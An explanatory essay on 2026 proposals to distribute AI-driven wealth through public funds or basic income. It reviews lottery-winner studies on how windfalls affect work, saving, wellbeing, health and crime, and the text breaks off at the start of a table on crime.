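# What Evidence on Sudden Unconditional Wealth Says About Distributing AI-Driven Abundance

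## Proposals to share AI wealth and how the evidence bears on them

An AI surplus is income or wealth that artificial intelligence creates beyond what it costs to produce, and that a society could share out. During 2026 a US senator, senior White House officials and two of the largest AI companies all discussed ways of sharing it. Some of them favour a public wealth fund, which holds assets that a government owns on behalf of its citizens and could pay everyone a regular dividend. Others point to a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone regardless of income or work. If the surplus is very large and governments pay it out, how will the money affect the people who get it?

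Nobody has paid out an AI surplus yet, but many people have received money they did not work for. Lottery players have won prizes, researchers have given cash to people chosen at random, Alaska has paid its residents a share of its oil wealth since 1982, and some countries have lived on oil and gas revenue for decades. Most of this money came as an unconditional cash transfer, meaning recipients did not have to work for it, spend it in a certain way or report on it. How far their experience applies to sharing AI wealth depends on how much the proposals would pay, to whom and for how long.

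### The proposals of 2026

On 6 April, OpenAI published a policy paper recommending a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and other firms adopting AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). The paper did not specify where the fund's first assets would come from (Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). Elsewhere, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a possible source, an annual tax of 2.5% of market value on companies above a certain size, payable in shares. In June, OpenAI still called the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" (*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

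At the start of July, the Financial Times reported a more concrete offer. OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares, and Altman wanted every leading US lab to put the same proportion into a fund modelled on Alaska's. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* valued OpenAI's part at about $42.6 billion and noted that no other lab had indicated it would join. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), the talks were very preliminary and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt. In Patterson and Mallaby's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Sebastian Mallaby said he suspected that Altman wanted to show investors, ahead of a stock-market listing, that the government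 was on OpenAI's side. Such motives bear on whether the fund will ever exist, but not on how a payment from it would affect a household.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have a share ten times as large. On 18 June he introduced S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could use them to block company decisions. His Senate office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual payout could start at more than $1,000 per person. Munis (2026) reported in *Make AI work for ordinary people* that Altman met Sanders that month and told him he agreed with public ownership but could not support a 50% stake.

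Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate. If unemployment is roughly 5%, its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, recommends training grants, wage insurance (which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job) and broader access to investment accounts. At 10%, the priority becomes more generous unemployment insurance. The policy includes basic income and wealth funds only for "unprecedented" levels of unemployment, where the company admits it is less certain of the right answers. The US rate at the time was 4.3%, according to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic also promised $200 million for research, including trials of promising policies.

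In an essay also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested paying for a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. He thinks people who lose their jobs also need meaning, purpose and agency, which matter more than money in the end and which policy cannot directly supply.

Vice President JD Vance opposes cash payments altogether. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* describes an interview in which Vance argued that redistribution makes the poor subservient to the rich and has "never provided a stable society". He prefers what the administration calls "pre-distribution", which would give ordinary people a stake in the companies and a say in how they share their gains. The administration has not decided how to do this. Munis relays a report that Commerce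 Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for Americans under 18.

For the recipient, owning shares differs less from receiving cash than Vance's argument implies, because shares that pay dividends also provide income without work. An account that a young adult can empty is closer to a lottery prize, while a fund that pays everyone a little each year is closer to Alaska's. Vance's claim about stability is at least partly historical, and several societies have relied on unearned income long enough to test it.

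Elon Musk describes the most generous future, which he calls "universal high income." He predicts that AI and robots will make goods so plentiful that everyone can live well and work becomes optional. The idea is not tied to any legislation or specific payment level.

As of early December 2026, none of these proposals is law. S. 4825 had one sponsor and had not moved past referral to the Senate Finance Committee when the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) recorded its status in the summer. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, found that the administration had made little progress on a national wealth fund since President Trump first proposed one in February 2025. But about seven in ten Americans in a June survey said the government should require AI companies to give half their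 stock to such a fund. In October, Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, still described the AI wealth fund as an idea under discussion, and considered it a bad one because technology companies differ so much from the industries that usually finance these funds.

### How large the payments would be

The Sanders estimate is easy to check. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for each of roughly 342 million Americans. Alaska's dividend for 2026 is $1,200.

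A payment that could replace part of a wage would cost far more. One large US trial paid $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year. Giving that amount to every American would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government now spends. At the same 5% rate, the fund would have to hold about $82 trillion. The world's sovereign wealth funds together manage a little over $10 trillion, according to The Fulcrum.

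The table applies the 5% rate to several cases. The last column gives the fund's value per person, which is also the one-off sum that would yield the same payment forever. For example, someone with $240,000 invested at 5% can draw $12,000 a year without touching the capital. The bottom row uses $50,000 to illustrate a "high income" because Musk has named no figure.

| Case | Fund | Total paid per year | Per person per year | Equivalent one-off sum |
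|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI alone | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 | $125 |
| 5% of all companies under the Sanders bill | $0.7 trillion | $35 billion | $100 | $2,000 |
| 50% of those companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| $1,000 a month for everyone | $82 trillion | $4.1 trillion | $12,000 | $240,000 |
| A "high income" of $50,000 | $342 trillion | $17 trillion | $50,000 | $1 million |

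The largest proposal now before Congress would pay about as much as Alaska does, while the scenarios people call abundance would give each person the equivalent of a substantial lottery prize. At $12,000 per person, a family of four would receive $48,000 a year, worth nearly a million dollars as a single sum. The payments in the bottom row would take more than half of current US output, so they make sense only if AI first makes the economy several times larger.

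The $82 trillion fund is less outlandish than it looks when measured per person. Norway's fund holds $2.1 trillion for fewer than six million people, or well over $300,000 each. But Norway had a lot of oil and a small population, and it spends the returns through the public budget rather than paying them directly to residents.

Even the $1,000 is optimistic. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, the fund could not sell its shares, so the payments would have to come from the companies' dividends. Large US companies typically pay out 1% to 2% of their market value each year, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms were not profitable. At a 1% yield, the annual payment would be about $200. Sanders replies that the public cannot lose money on shares it gets for free. It would have no purchase price to lose, but a crash in AI stocks would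 still hurt households that had come to count on the payment. A diversified fund like the one in OpenAI's paper would reduce the harm.

### The terms economists use

The central worry about unearned money is that people will stop working. Economists separate two reasons why they might work less. The first is the income effect: people work less because they have more money, even though wages and tax rates haven't changed. For example, a nurse earning $30 an hour who starts to receive $12,000 a year might cut her week from 40 hours to 38, though her hourly pay is the same. The second is that a programme can reduce what people gain from working. An extra hour brings home less if a benefit shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar a person earns, or if the government pays for the benefit with a higher tax on wages. A dividend from a wealth fund has only an income effect, while a basic income funded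 by wage taxes also reduces the gain from working.

The marginal propensity to earn measures the income effect as the change in earnings for each extra dollar of unearned money. Over a 50-week year the nurse gives up 100 hours of work, or $3,000 in earnings, so her marginal propensity to earn is −3,000/12,000, or −0.25, and she ends the year $9,000 better off. Lottery studies can report very different figures for the same behaviour, depending on how they count the prize. If a winner of $240,000 then earns $1,200 less every year, a study that treats the prize as $12,000 a year reports −0.10, while one that divides a single year's loss by the whole prize reports −0.005. The marginal propensity to consume is the equivalent measure for spending, so a person who gets $1,000 and spends $300 of it within a year has a one-year figure of 0.30.

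Every such estimate comes with a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the study's data. Suppose a trial estimates the marginal propensity to earn at −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to +0.05. For someone who receives $12,000 a year, that interval runs from earning $3,000 less to earning $600 more. Because it includes zero, a newspaper might report that the money had "no significant effect" on work, but the data are just as compatible with a fairly large effect. Small trials have wide intervals, and many disagreements about basic income arise because people mistake a wide interval that includes zero for evidence of no effect.

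For outcomes without a natural unit, such as stress or life satisfaction, researchers report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. If scores on a distress questionnaire have a standard deviation of 10 points, a fall of 2 points is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

General-equilibrium effects work through prices, wages and demand, and they appear only when many people in an economy get money. An extra $1,000 a month for one tenant doesn't change their rent, but if every tenant in a town with no empty flats gets the same sum, landlords can raise rents and take part of the money. The effects can also be helpful, as when recipients spend more in local shops and the shops hire more workers.

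### What each kind of evidence can show

Lottery prizes come closest in size to AI-driven abundance. Among people who hold the same number of tickets, chance alone decides who wins, so a lottery is a natural experiment, a real event that assigns money almost at random without a researcher arranging it. Economists can compare large winners with small winners or losers for decades afterwards to estimate the effects of a big windfall. But winners are few and scattered, so their neighbours keep working and local rents and wages do not change. A prize also arrives once, often in middle age, and people who play lotteries may differ from people who do not.

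A randomised trial, in which researchers assign the money by chance, gives the cleanest comparison. They can also choose what to measure, from blood pressure to how participants spend each hour. The main weakness is that trials end. Someone who knows that the payments will stop after three years has good reason to keep a job, or to take a degree while the money lasts, and neither choice is strong evidence of how people would respond to a payment for life. The total is also modest, since three years at $1,000 a month comes to $36,000, while a permanent payment of the same size is worth $240,000. Most trials in rich countries pay too few people to affect prices, though some in poor countries have paid entire villages.

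Dividends are permanent, unlike the payments in trials, and they go to everyone, so their measured effects include any changes in rents, wages and local demand. But paying everyone also makes the effects harder to study. Because every Alaskan gets the money, there are no unpaid Alaskans to compare them with, and economists have to construct a comparison group from other states. The payments are also usually small, although some Native American nations with profitable casinos have paid their members much more.

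Countries that live on resource rent, income from oil or minerals beyond the cost of extracting them, are the only cases where unearned money has been very large, lasting and shared across a whole society. They have no control group, because nobody can observe Kuwait without oil, and oil changes a country's politics, currency and immigration at the same time as household budgets. Much of the money also reaches citizens as government jobs and cheap fuel, which affect behaviour differently from cash. Researchers can observe whether a society stays stable while most of its income is unearned, but they can seldom establish that the income was the cause.

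## Lottery winners: work, spending and saving

A lottery draws its winners at random from the tickets sold. Someone who buys ten tickets a week is ten times as likely to win as someone who buys one, and may also differ in income, age or attitude to money. Comparing winners with everyone else would therefore mix up the effect of the prize with the effects of these differences.

### Finding a fair comparison

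One way to measure the effect of winning is to compare people who won a lot with people who won a little. Both groups played and won, and in most draws the size of a prize doesn't depend on how many tickets the winner holds. Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote used this method in 2001, in a survey of about 500 Massachusetts Lottery players who let them see their earnings records. The main prizes had a median of $750,000 in 2016 dollars and were paid in yearly instalments over 20 years. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* that the 2001 results are somewhat sensitive to the few people who won more than $2 million. Some people also didn't answer the survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

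Cesarini and colleagues could do better because Swedish records show how many chances each player had. They combined three lotteries, with about 200,000 working-age players and $650 million in prizes. The first was a monthly subscription lottery, where they matched each big winner with up to 100 non-winners of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets. The second was a savings account that awarded prizes instead of interest, with one ticket for every 100 kronor in the account. About half of all Swedes had such an account in the late 1980s. The researchers compared people who won the same number of prizes in the same draw, and also matched them on account balance where it affected the prize. The third was a scratch card whose winners went on a morning television show and drew another ticket to find out how much they had won. Most of the prizes were small, but almost 1,500 were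 worth $140,000 or more, and much of the information comes from these large prizes.

American tax records show when people won the lottery but not how many tickets they bought. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares winners with people who won in later years. The later winners' earnings before they won show what the earlier winners would probably have earned without the prize. The January 2023 version of the paper covers 90,731 people aged 21 to 64 who won at least $30,000. The median gain, after tax and divided by the number of adults in the household, was about $44,000. The two groups' earnings moved in parallel in the seven years before the win, which supports the comparison. Using people who never won as the comparison group gave almost the same results.

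The newest of the four studies, *Consumption, Savings, and Earnings Responses to Financial Windfalls* (Chakrabarti, d'Astous and colleagues, 2025), follows about 40,000 winners in one Canadian province from 2003 to 2021. It uses both the timing and the size of each prize, and links the winners to tax records and, separately, to credit reports. The prizes were much smaller, averaging about 9,500 Canadian dollars. The Canadian figures in this section come from a December 2025 draft marked preliminary. Chakrabarti and colleagues issued a new version in October 2026, so the numbers may have changed.

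### How much less winners work

All four teams found that people who win money earn less afterwards. In Sweden, pre-tax earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize each year. A winner of a million kronor, about $140,000, earned roughly 11,000 kronor less a year, or 5.5% of average earnings in the sample. Earnings fell immediately and were still lower more than ten years later. The drop was similar across sex, age and education. Most of the drop came from shorter hours. Winners were no more likely than others to change employer, industry or occupation.

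Golosov and colleagues found a fall in earnings about twice as large in the United States, at $2.30 a year for every $100 won. Winners' wages dropped by about 10% in the first year and fell slightly further after that. In Canada the fall averaged $3.20 a year per $100 won, but it faded and by the sixth year was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. It may have faded because most Canadian prizes were too small to support shorter hours for long.

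Income from self-employment fell after a lottery win in both Sweden and the United States, so winners were not leaving their jobs to earn more on their own. This does not support the hope that a secure income would encourage people to start businesses. Some winners may have been entrepreneurs held back by a lack of money, but too few to show up in the average.

Winners' spouses also cut back on work, though by less than the winners did. In Sweden, including the spouse's lost earnings makes the household's total response 23% larger than the winner's alone. Cesarini and colleagues found that the winning partner consistently reacted more than the other. They could therefore reject the idea that couples simply pool their money, since pooling would make it irrelevant who held the ticket. A dividend paid to each adult separately might therefore affect work differently from the same total paid to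 one member of the household.

### Who quits, and what a very large prize does

Most winners keep working. In the US data, each $100,000 of after-tax winnings reduced the share of winners with a job by 3.7 percentage points, averaged over the next five years. About 79% of winners had a job two years before they won, so if 100 typical players each won $100,000, about 75 would have a job instead of 79. In Canada, the reduction ranged from one to three points per 100,000 Canadian dollars and faded over time.

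Low earners were more likely to quit, but high earners gave up more pay. Among the quarter of US winners with the lowest incomes, employment fell by 5.2 percentage points per $100,000 won, compared with 2.3 points in the top quarter. But household earnings fell by $1.30 a year per $100 won in the bottom quarter and $3.10 in the top one. A manager who drops one day a week may give up more pay than a cleaner who stops working. Among all winners, people leaving work entirely accounted for about half of the fall in wages.

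Larger prizes reduce winners' earnings more in total, but in the United States the reduction per dollar won shrinks quickly as prizes grow. Golosov and colleagues found that winners of $30,000 to $300,000 reduced their earnings by more than $5.50 a year for every $100 won, while winners of more than $1 million reduced theirs by less than $1. This is partly because people can't give up more than they earn. Someone who earns $35,000 a year and wins $5 million can give up at most $35,000 a year, or 70 cents per $100, even if they never work again. The low figure for jackpot winners therefore doesn't show that they are attached to their jobs.

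The Swedish team found little evidence that the response per krona depended on prize size, so doubling the money roughly doubles the reduction in work, at least within the range of prizes studied. In the American pattern, the first dollars cause most of the reduction, and beyond some point extra money changes little because people have already cut back as far as they want or can. The difference matters if AI income becomes very large, but neither study includes many very large prizes. Only about 1% of the American winners received $2.8 million or more before tax.

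### What winners do with the rest

Lottery winners also keep much of the money. To test this, Golosov and colleagues estimated in two ways how much prize money winners used each year. The first method assumed that winners spread the money evenly over the rest of their lives, which gives an average of $7,497 a year. The second dropped that assumption and estimated winners' wealth from the interest, dividends and other investment income on their tax returns, which gives $8,265 a year. The two figures are close enough to suggest that the average winner spread the money out much as the textbook model predicts.

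For each dollar of this yearly unearned income, households earned about 50 cents less, a marginal propensity to earn of about −0.50. They also paid about 10 cents less tax on their earnings, so they had 60 cents more to spend (1.00 − 0.50 + 0.10). At this rate, the nurse in the earlier example, who receives $12,000 a year, would earn $6,000 less, compared with $1,200 less at −0.10. Households in the bottom quarter spent most of their extra income, while those at the top used more of it to work less.

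The 60 cents is a calculation, because tax returns do not show what people buy. The Canadian data record credit card spending, which rose by about $82 a quarter for each $10,000 won and stayed higher for at least two years. Canadians put roughly 40% of their spending on cards, so Chakrabarti and colleagues scaled this up to about 18 cents of total spending per dollar won over two years. Winners saved another 24 cents, with 8 cents going to debt and 16 cents to investments. Their earnings fell by 10 cents over the same period. These figures add up to 52 cents, and some of the rest may have gone into homes or tax-free savings accounts, which the data did not cover.

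In Canada, poorer winners spent more of the money and richer ones saved more and cut back more on work:

| Over two years, per dollar won | Below-median neighbourhood income | Above-median neighbourhood income |
|---|---|---|
| Spent | $0.29 | $0.15 |
| Saved or used to repay debt | $0.15 | $0.35 |
| Reduction in earnings | $0.05 | $0.16 |

Chance could explain the difference in spending between the two halves. The gap is wider at the extremes, with winners spending about 52 cents in the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods and 9 cents in the richest. Winners are grouped by the income of their neighbourhood, an area of a few hundred people, so a rich winner in a poor neighbourhood counts as poor. The saving figures are rougher still, because the investment part is estimated by scaling up small changes in taxable income using assumed rates of return.

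### One prize, several answers

Imbens and his co-authors found that winners earned about 11 cents less for each dollar of unearned income. Swedish estimates of the lifetime reduction range from 17 cents for a winner aged 20 to 4 cents for one aged 60, while an American estimate is 50 cents. Much of the difference comes from how economists count the prize money.

Take a 50-year-old who wins $100,000 after tax, plans to retire at 65 and expects to live to 80. At the average Swedish rate, the winner's earnings fall by $1,100 a year, and at the average American rate they fall by $2,300. To compare these losses with a yearly income, an economist has to turn the prize into one. Golosov and colleagues used the standard annuity formula:

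yearly income = prize × [r ÷ (1 + r)] ÷ [1 − (1 + r)^−n]

They set r, the interest rate after tax and inflation, at 2.5%, and n is the number of yearly payments. A winner paid yearly from age 50 through 80 gets 31 payments of about $4,560 each. The payments then stop, unlike those from a wealth fund.

The table divides the same two losses in different ways. To show the effect of taxes, it applies an assumed 30% rate to both prizes and earnings.

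| How the loss is measured | At the Swedish rate | At the US rate |
|---|---|---|
| One year's loss ÷ the whole prize | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| One year's loss ÷ the yearly income of $4,560 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| One year's loss ÷ a twentieth of the prize before tax ($7,143) | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| All losses until 65 ÷ the whole prize | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| The same, counting only lost take-home pay | 0.12 | 0.24 |

With the American winner's behaviour held fixed, the estimate ranges from 0.24 to 0.50 depending on the method, even without the first row. The lifetime figures are lower because the prize also has to support the winner from 65 to 80, when they have no wages to give up. This is also why the Swedish estimate is so low at age 60. A 60-year-old may cut their earnings as much this year as a 30-year-old, but has few working years left. The Swedish lifetime estimates use take-home pay, as in the bottom row.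 Cesarini and colleagues gave an average of 0.11 in a 2015 version of their paper.

The third row measures the prize roughly as the Massachusetts team did, before tax and divided into 20 instalments. Counting the prize before tax overstates what the winner can spend, so the response per dollar looks smaller. The estimate is still 0.32, compared with 0.11 in Massachusetts, but the Massachusetts prizes were also much larger, and larger American prizes have less effect per dollar. Golosov and colleagues report that their results match those of the earlier US studies once they use the same measures of earnings and winnings.

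The American response is still about twice the Swedish one in every row, whichever method is used. Golosov and colleagues also found smaller effects in Europe when they used comparable measures, and they warn against using one country's estimate to predict what will happen in another.

The second row is the most useful for a dividend, because a dividend is also a yearly income. The average American prize was worth about $8,000 a year after tax, within the $6,000 to $12,000 range of well-known basic-income proposals. The Becker Friedman Institute calculates from these results that a basic income of $12,000 would reduce average household earnings by more than $6,000 a year, but a large US trial that paid $1,000 a month found a smaller response.

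The 0.50 should also be treated with some care because it is an average over prizes of all sizes. A $100,000 winner belongs to the group whose earnings fell by more than $5.50 per $100 won. For our 50-year-old, that would be more than $5,500 a year, well above the $4,560 the prize can provide. Winners could make up the lost earnings for a few years by spending the prize quickly, but not until they are 80. So either winners of smaller prizes use up their money much faster than the formula assumes, or the estimate for them is too high.

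### Do most winners go broke?

No study appears to support the popular claim that 70% of lottery winners go broke within a few years. News stories often attribute the figure to the National Endowment for Financial Education, a US non-profit, but in 2018 it said that the figure did not come from its research and that it could not confirm the figure. A milder version of the claim appears in the title of Dunkley (2018), *Nearly One-Third of U.S. Lottery Winners Declare Bankruptcy*.

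Spectacular stories reinforce the belief. The Roosevelt Institute's *Understanding the Effects of Windfalls* (2023) mentions Jack Whittaker, a West Virginia jackpot winner whose later misfortunes the press covered at length. Newspapers have little reason to write about a winner who paid off the mortgage and went back to work. The Roosevelt Institute reviewed the research and concluded that people generally spend substantial windfalls with restraint.

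The best direct evidence on bankruptcy comes from a 2011 paper by Scott Hankins, Mark Hoekstra and Paige Marta Skiba, who matched about 35,000 Florida lottery winners from 1993 to 2002 with public bankruptcy records. Roughly 5% of the winners filed for bankruptcy within five years, far below 70% or even a third. GGB News' *Lottery Winnings Change Winners Lives Less Than You Think* reports that people who won $50,000 to $150,000 were about as likely to go bankrupt as people who won less than $10,000.

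That result is still disappointing for anyone who hopes a single payment will fix a household's finances. The large winners were about half as likely to file for bankruptcy in the first two years, but more likely to file in the third to fifth, so the money mostly postponed bankruptcy. GGB News infers that the winners "simply frittered away their winnings". The comparison of debts and assets behind that inference shows that winners who later filed for bankruptcy had little left from the prize, but it excludes the other 95% of winners.

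Bankruptcy is also a crude measure, because a winner who spends every dollar without going into debt would not appear in the Florida figures. The American and Canadian evidence on saving is more informative, and it suggests that typical winners keep a good part of the money for years. Large-prize winners in Sweden also report greater life satisfaction long afterwards, which would be surprising if ruin were widespread. These methods cannot show what happens to people who win tens of millions, because there are too few of them.

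Some of the financial harm may fall on people who did not win. In *Peers' Income and Financial Distress* (2018), Agarwal, Mikhed and Scholnick found that when a Canadian won a larger prize, more of the winner's neighbours went bankrupt and the neighbours borrowed more, probably because they were trying to keep up with purchases such as a new car or kitchen. If so, a payment to everyone would cause less of this harm, because it would not suddenly make one household richer than its neighbours.

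### Who plays the lottery

Lottery players are less unusual than their reputation implies. Innovations Report's *Research Looks at Financial Consequences of Winning the Lottery* cites a 2005 finding that more than half of American adults had played in the past year. Golosov and colleagues compared their winners, two years before the win, with all US tax filers of working age:

| | Winners | All tax filers |
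|---|---|---|
| Average wages | $34,541 | $33,005 |
| Employed | 79% | 80% |
| Average age | 44 | 42 |
| Women | 39% | 51% |
| Married | 45% | 58% |
| Homeowners | 45% | 49% |

The winners were spread fairly evenly across the income distribution, with 28% in the poorest quarter and 27% in the richest. Canadian winners had credit scores, debts and card spending close to those of the general population, but were somewhat more likely to be behind on payments and less likely to have a credit card.

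The similarities are reassuring but incomplete. People who play every week win more often than people who buy one ticket a year, so frequent players make up a larger share of winners than of all players. Frequent players may be less patient than others, or more eager to leave their jobs, and tax records don't show either trait. The shortage of women and married people among winners is easier to deal with, because researchers can estimate effects for each group separately. In Sweden, men and women responded similarly.

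In the Swedish study, more than a third of the prize money came from prize-linked accounts, whose holders kept their deposits whether they won or not. Many of them were savers who liked the chance of a prize, and saving this way is quite different from buying scratch cards. Including them makes it harder to argue that only habitual gamblers earn less after winning. But it could also partly explain why the Swedish response is smaller than the American one, if people who save also stick to their routines.

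The winners' ages limit how well these results apply to a permanent dividend more than their gambling habits do. The Swedish and American teams studied people who won between the ages of 21 and 64, most of whom had already chosen an occupation and built their lives around a wage. A permanent dividend would also reach teenagers deciding whether to train for a job at all. The Swedish estimate of −0.17 at age 20 covers a whole working life, but Cesarini and colleagues had to use a model to extend it beyond the first ten years after a win, and even their youngest winners had grown up expecting to support themselves.

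## Lottery winners: health, happiness, crime and family life

Lottery winners work somewhat less and keep much of their money for years, but many people believe they end up no happier than anyone else. This belief comes in large part from a 1978 paper by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, who compared 22 winners of large prizes in the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas. The two groups did not differ significantly in how happy they were, had been or expected to be. The result became a standard example of hedonic adaptation, people's tendency to get used to better circumstances and raise their expectations.

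Brickman and his co-authors compared 22 lottery winners with 22 other people in 1978, too few to settle whether winning made people happier. With groups that small, researchers can reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.85 standard deviations, or roughly 1.5 points on a happiness scale from 0 to 10. *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2018) converts the 1978 result into an effect per $100,000. For the average prize of about $1.2 million in 2011 dollars, its figures imply that winners were 0.17 standard deviations happier, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to +0.74, so they could have been much happier than the comparison group or noticeably less happy. The comparison group also came from phone books, so its members may have differed from lottery players in other ways.

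### Judging life and feeling good

Lindqvist and his co-authors ran a much larger survey and published the results in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2020. In 2016, Sweden's statistics agency sent questionnaires to people who had played in one of three lotteries 5 to 22 years earlier. The 3,362 people who responded (69%) had won $277 million in total. As in the Swedish work study, the researchers compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. The invitation did not mention lotteries, so that people would not have their prize in mind when they answered.

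| Measure | Effect per $100,000, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life overall | 0.037 | 0.010 to 0.064 | 0.07 on a scale of 0–10 |
| Satisfaction with personal finances | 0.067 | 0.043 to 0.091 | 0.09 on a scale of 1–6 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.043 | 0.03 on a scale of 0–10 |
| Mental health | 0.013 | −0.018 to 0.044 | 0.07 on a scale of 12–48 |

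The life satisfaction question asks people to judge how their life is going, and having money in the bank is a good reason to give a higher score. The mental health questionnaire asks how often they had particular good and bad feelings during the past two weeks. A winner who no longer worries about retirement may rate life more highly but still sleep badly and argue with relatives. The happiness question mixes judgement and feelings, since it asks how happy people are "all things considered".

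Life satisfaction and happiness were strongly correlated (0.86), but the prizes raised life satisfaction more than happiness, and the difference was statistically significant. The gain in life satisfaction came mostly from people being more satisfied with their finances. When Lindqvist and colleagues controlled for financial satisfaction, the effect on life satisfaction shrank by 73%. They found no clear effect on satisfaction with health, friends, relatives or home, and only a borderline effect on satisfaction with spare time.

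The gains lasted, unlike the improvements in wellbeing that faded in some US cash trials. Among people who had won at least 11 years before the survey, each $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.058 standard deviations, if anything more than the average effect. Winners therefore did not adapt completely, though an early rise in happiness could have partly worn off before the survey, which nobody answered within five years of winning.

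The gains were also small. A prize of $240,000, the equivalent of $12,000 a year, would raise life satisfaction by about 0.17 points on a scale where the average was 7.2. That is roughly what comparing richer and poorer Swedes would predict. For happiness and mental health, the effect was only about a third of what such a comparison would predict. Much of the link between income and these two outcomes must therefore have another explanation, such as happier and healthier people finding it easier to earn money.

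Some winners received monthly instalments for 10 to 50 years, the type of prize in these lotteries most like a dividend. Only people who won lump sums showed clear gains in wellbeing. This is weak evidence against instalments, because the monthly prizes were larger on average and each extra dollar may matter less in a large prize. The comparison was also one of 20 between subgroups, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance.

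Earlier lottery surveys reported far larger effects. Jonathan Gardner and Andrew Oswald studied 137 British winners in 2007, with an average prize of about $8,800. Scaled up, their result implies that $100,000 would improve mental health by almost three standard deviations, more than 200 times the Swedish estimate. Small samples with small prizes tend to produce such figures, because only an exaggerated result can reach statistical significance. Lindqvist and colleagues calculated that if the true effect on mental health were at the top of their own confidence interval, the three earlier studies that reported a significant effect would have had only a 5% to 7% chance of finding one. Any significant result would have been at least five times too large on average.

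### Health, smoking and drinking

Wealthier people live longer on average, in Sweden as elsewhere, but evidence from Swedish lottery winners suggests that money itself is not the main reason. In *Wealth, Health, and Child Development*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2016) studied winners using registers of deaths, hospital stays and prescriptions. The prizes totaled almost $1 billion, about a hundred times more than in any earlier lottery study of health. They found no effect on adults' mortality or use of health care, except perhaps a small fall in the use of drugs for anxiety and insomnia. The effect of wealth on deaths within ten years was less than a sixth of what the correlation between wealth and mortality would predict.

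*Association Between Lottery Prize Size and Self-reported Health Habits* (Östling, Cesarini and Lindqvist, 2020) used the 2016 survey to study habits that registers do not record. Each $100,000 won changed the number of cigarettes smoked by −0.006 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.038 to 0.026) and scores on a screening test for heavy drinking by 0.003 (−0.027 to 0.033). The effects on exercise, diet and overall health were just as close to zero. These averages do not support the idea that sudden wealth typically leads people to drink heavily, though a few winners could still have been badly harmed.

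British evidence is less reassuring. *Winning Big but Feeling No Better?*, a 2015 paper by Bénédicte Apouey and Andrew Clark, covers winners in a long-running household survey. *Is owning your home good for your health?*, an English study of housing subsidies, summarises the finding from that survey as better mental health but more smoking and social drinking after larger wins. The average prize was only about $5,800, and Apouey and Clark did not know which lotteries people had played. They also studied winners within a few years of the win, whereas the Swedish researchers waited at least five years.

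Both results could be right if people celebrate for a while and then return to their old habits. In that case the Swedish survey would miss the celebration. A yearly dividend is more like a series of small wins than one large prize, so even a brief effect could come back every year.

An older Swedish study by Mikael Lindahl also seems to conflict with the newer ones, but it deserves much less weight because its estimate is less precise. *Income, Self-Rated Health, and Morbidity*, a review of studies that followed people over time, reports that Lindahl found winning 100,000 kronor improved general health by 3%. The confidence interval for this effect, rescaled to $100,000, ran from 0.00 to 0.50 standard deviations, compared with −0.03 to 0.03 for the similar index that Östling and colleagues used.

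### Winners' children

Children from richer families tend to be healthier and do better at school, but parents' lottery prizes had almost no effect on children's school results or their cognitive and social skills. Cesarini and colleagues estimated these effects precisely enough to rule out effects nearly as large as the correlation with family income would suggest. At least in Sweden, having more money at home does not seem to explain why children of well-off parents do better at school.

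The results for children's health are less clear. Children of winners went into hospital more often in the years after the win, which may mean that they were ill more often or that their parents sought more care. Winning may also have reduced obesity at around age 18, but the researchers could measure this only for sons because they used military conscription records. For most other health outcomes, the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out either no effect of parents' money or an effect as large as the correlation with family income suggests.

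### Crime

Poverty and crime go together more closely than almost any two things social scientists measure. In the United States, men in the poorest tenth of the population are 60 times as likely as men in the richest tenth to receive a prison sentence within a five-year period. In Sweden they are 20 times as likely. To find out how much of this is due to money, Cesarini, Isen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?*, matched lottery winners in both countries to criminal records:

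| Group | Outcome | Average risk | Change per $100,000, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
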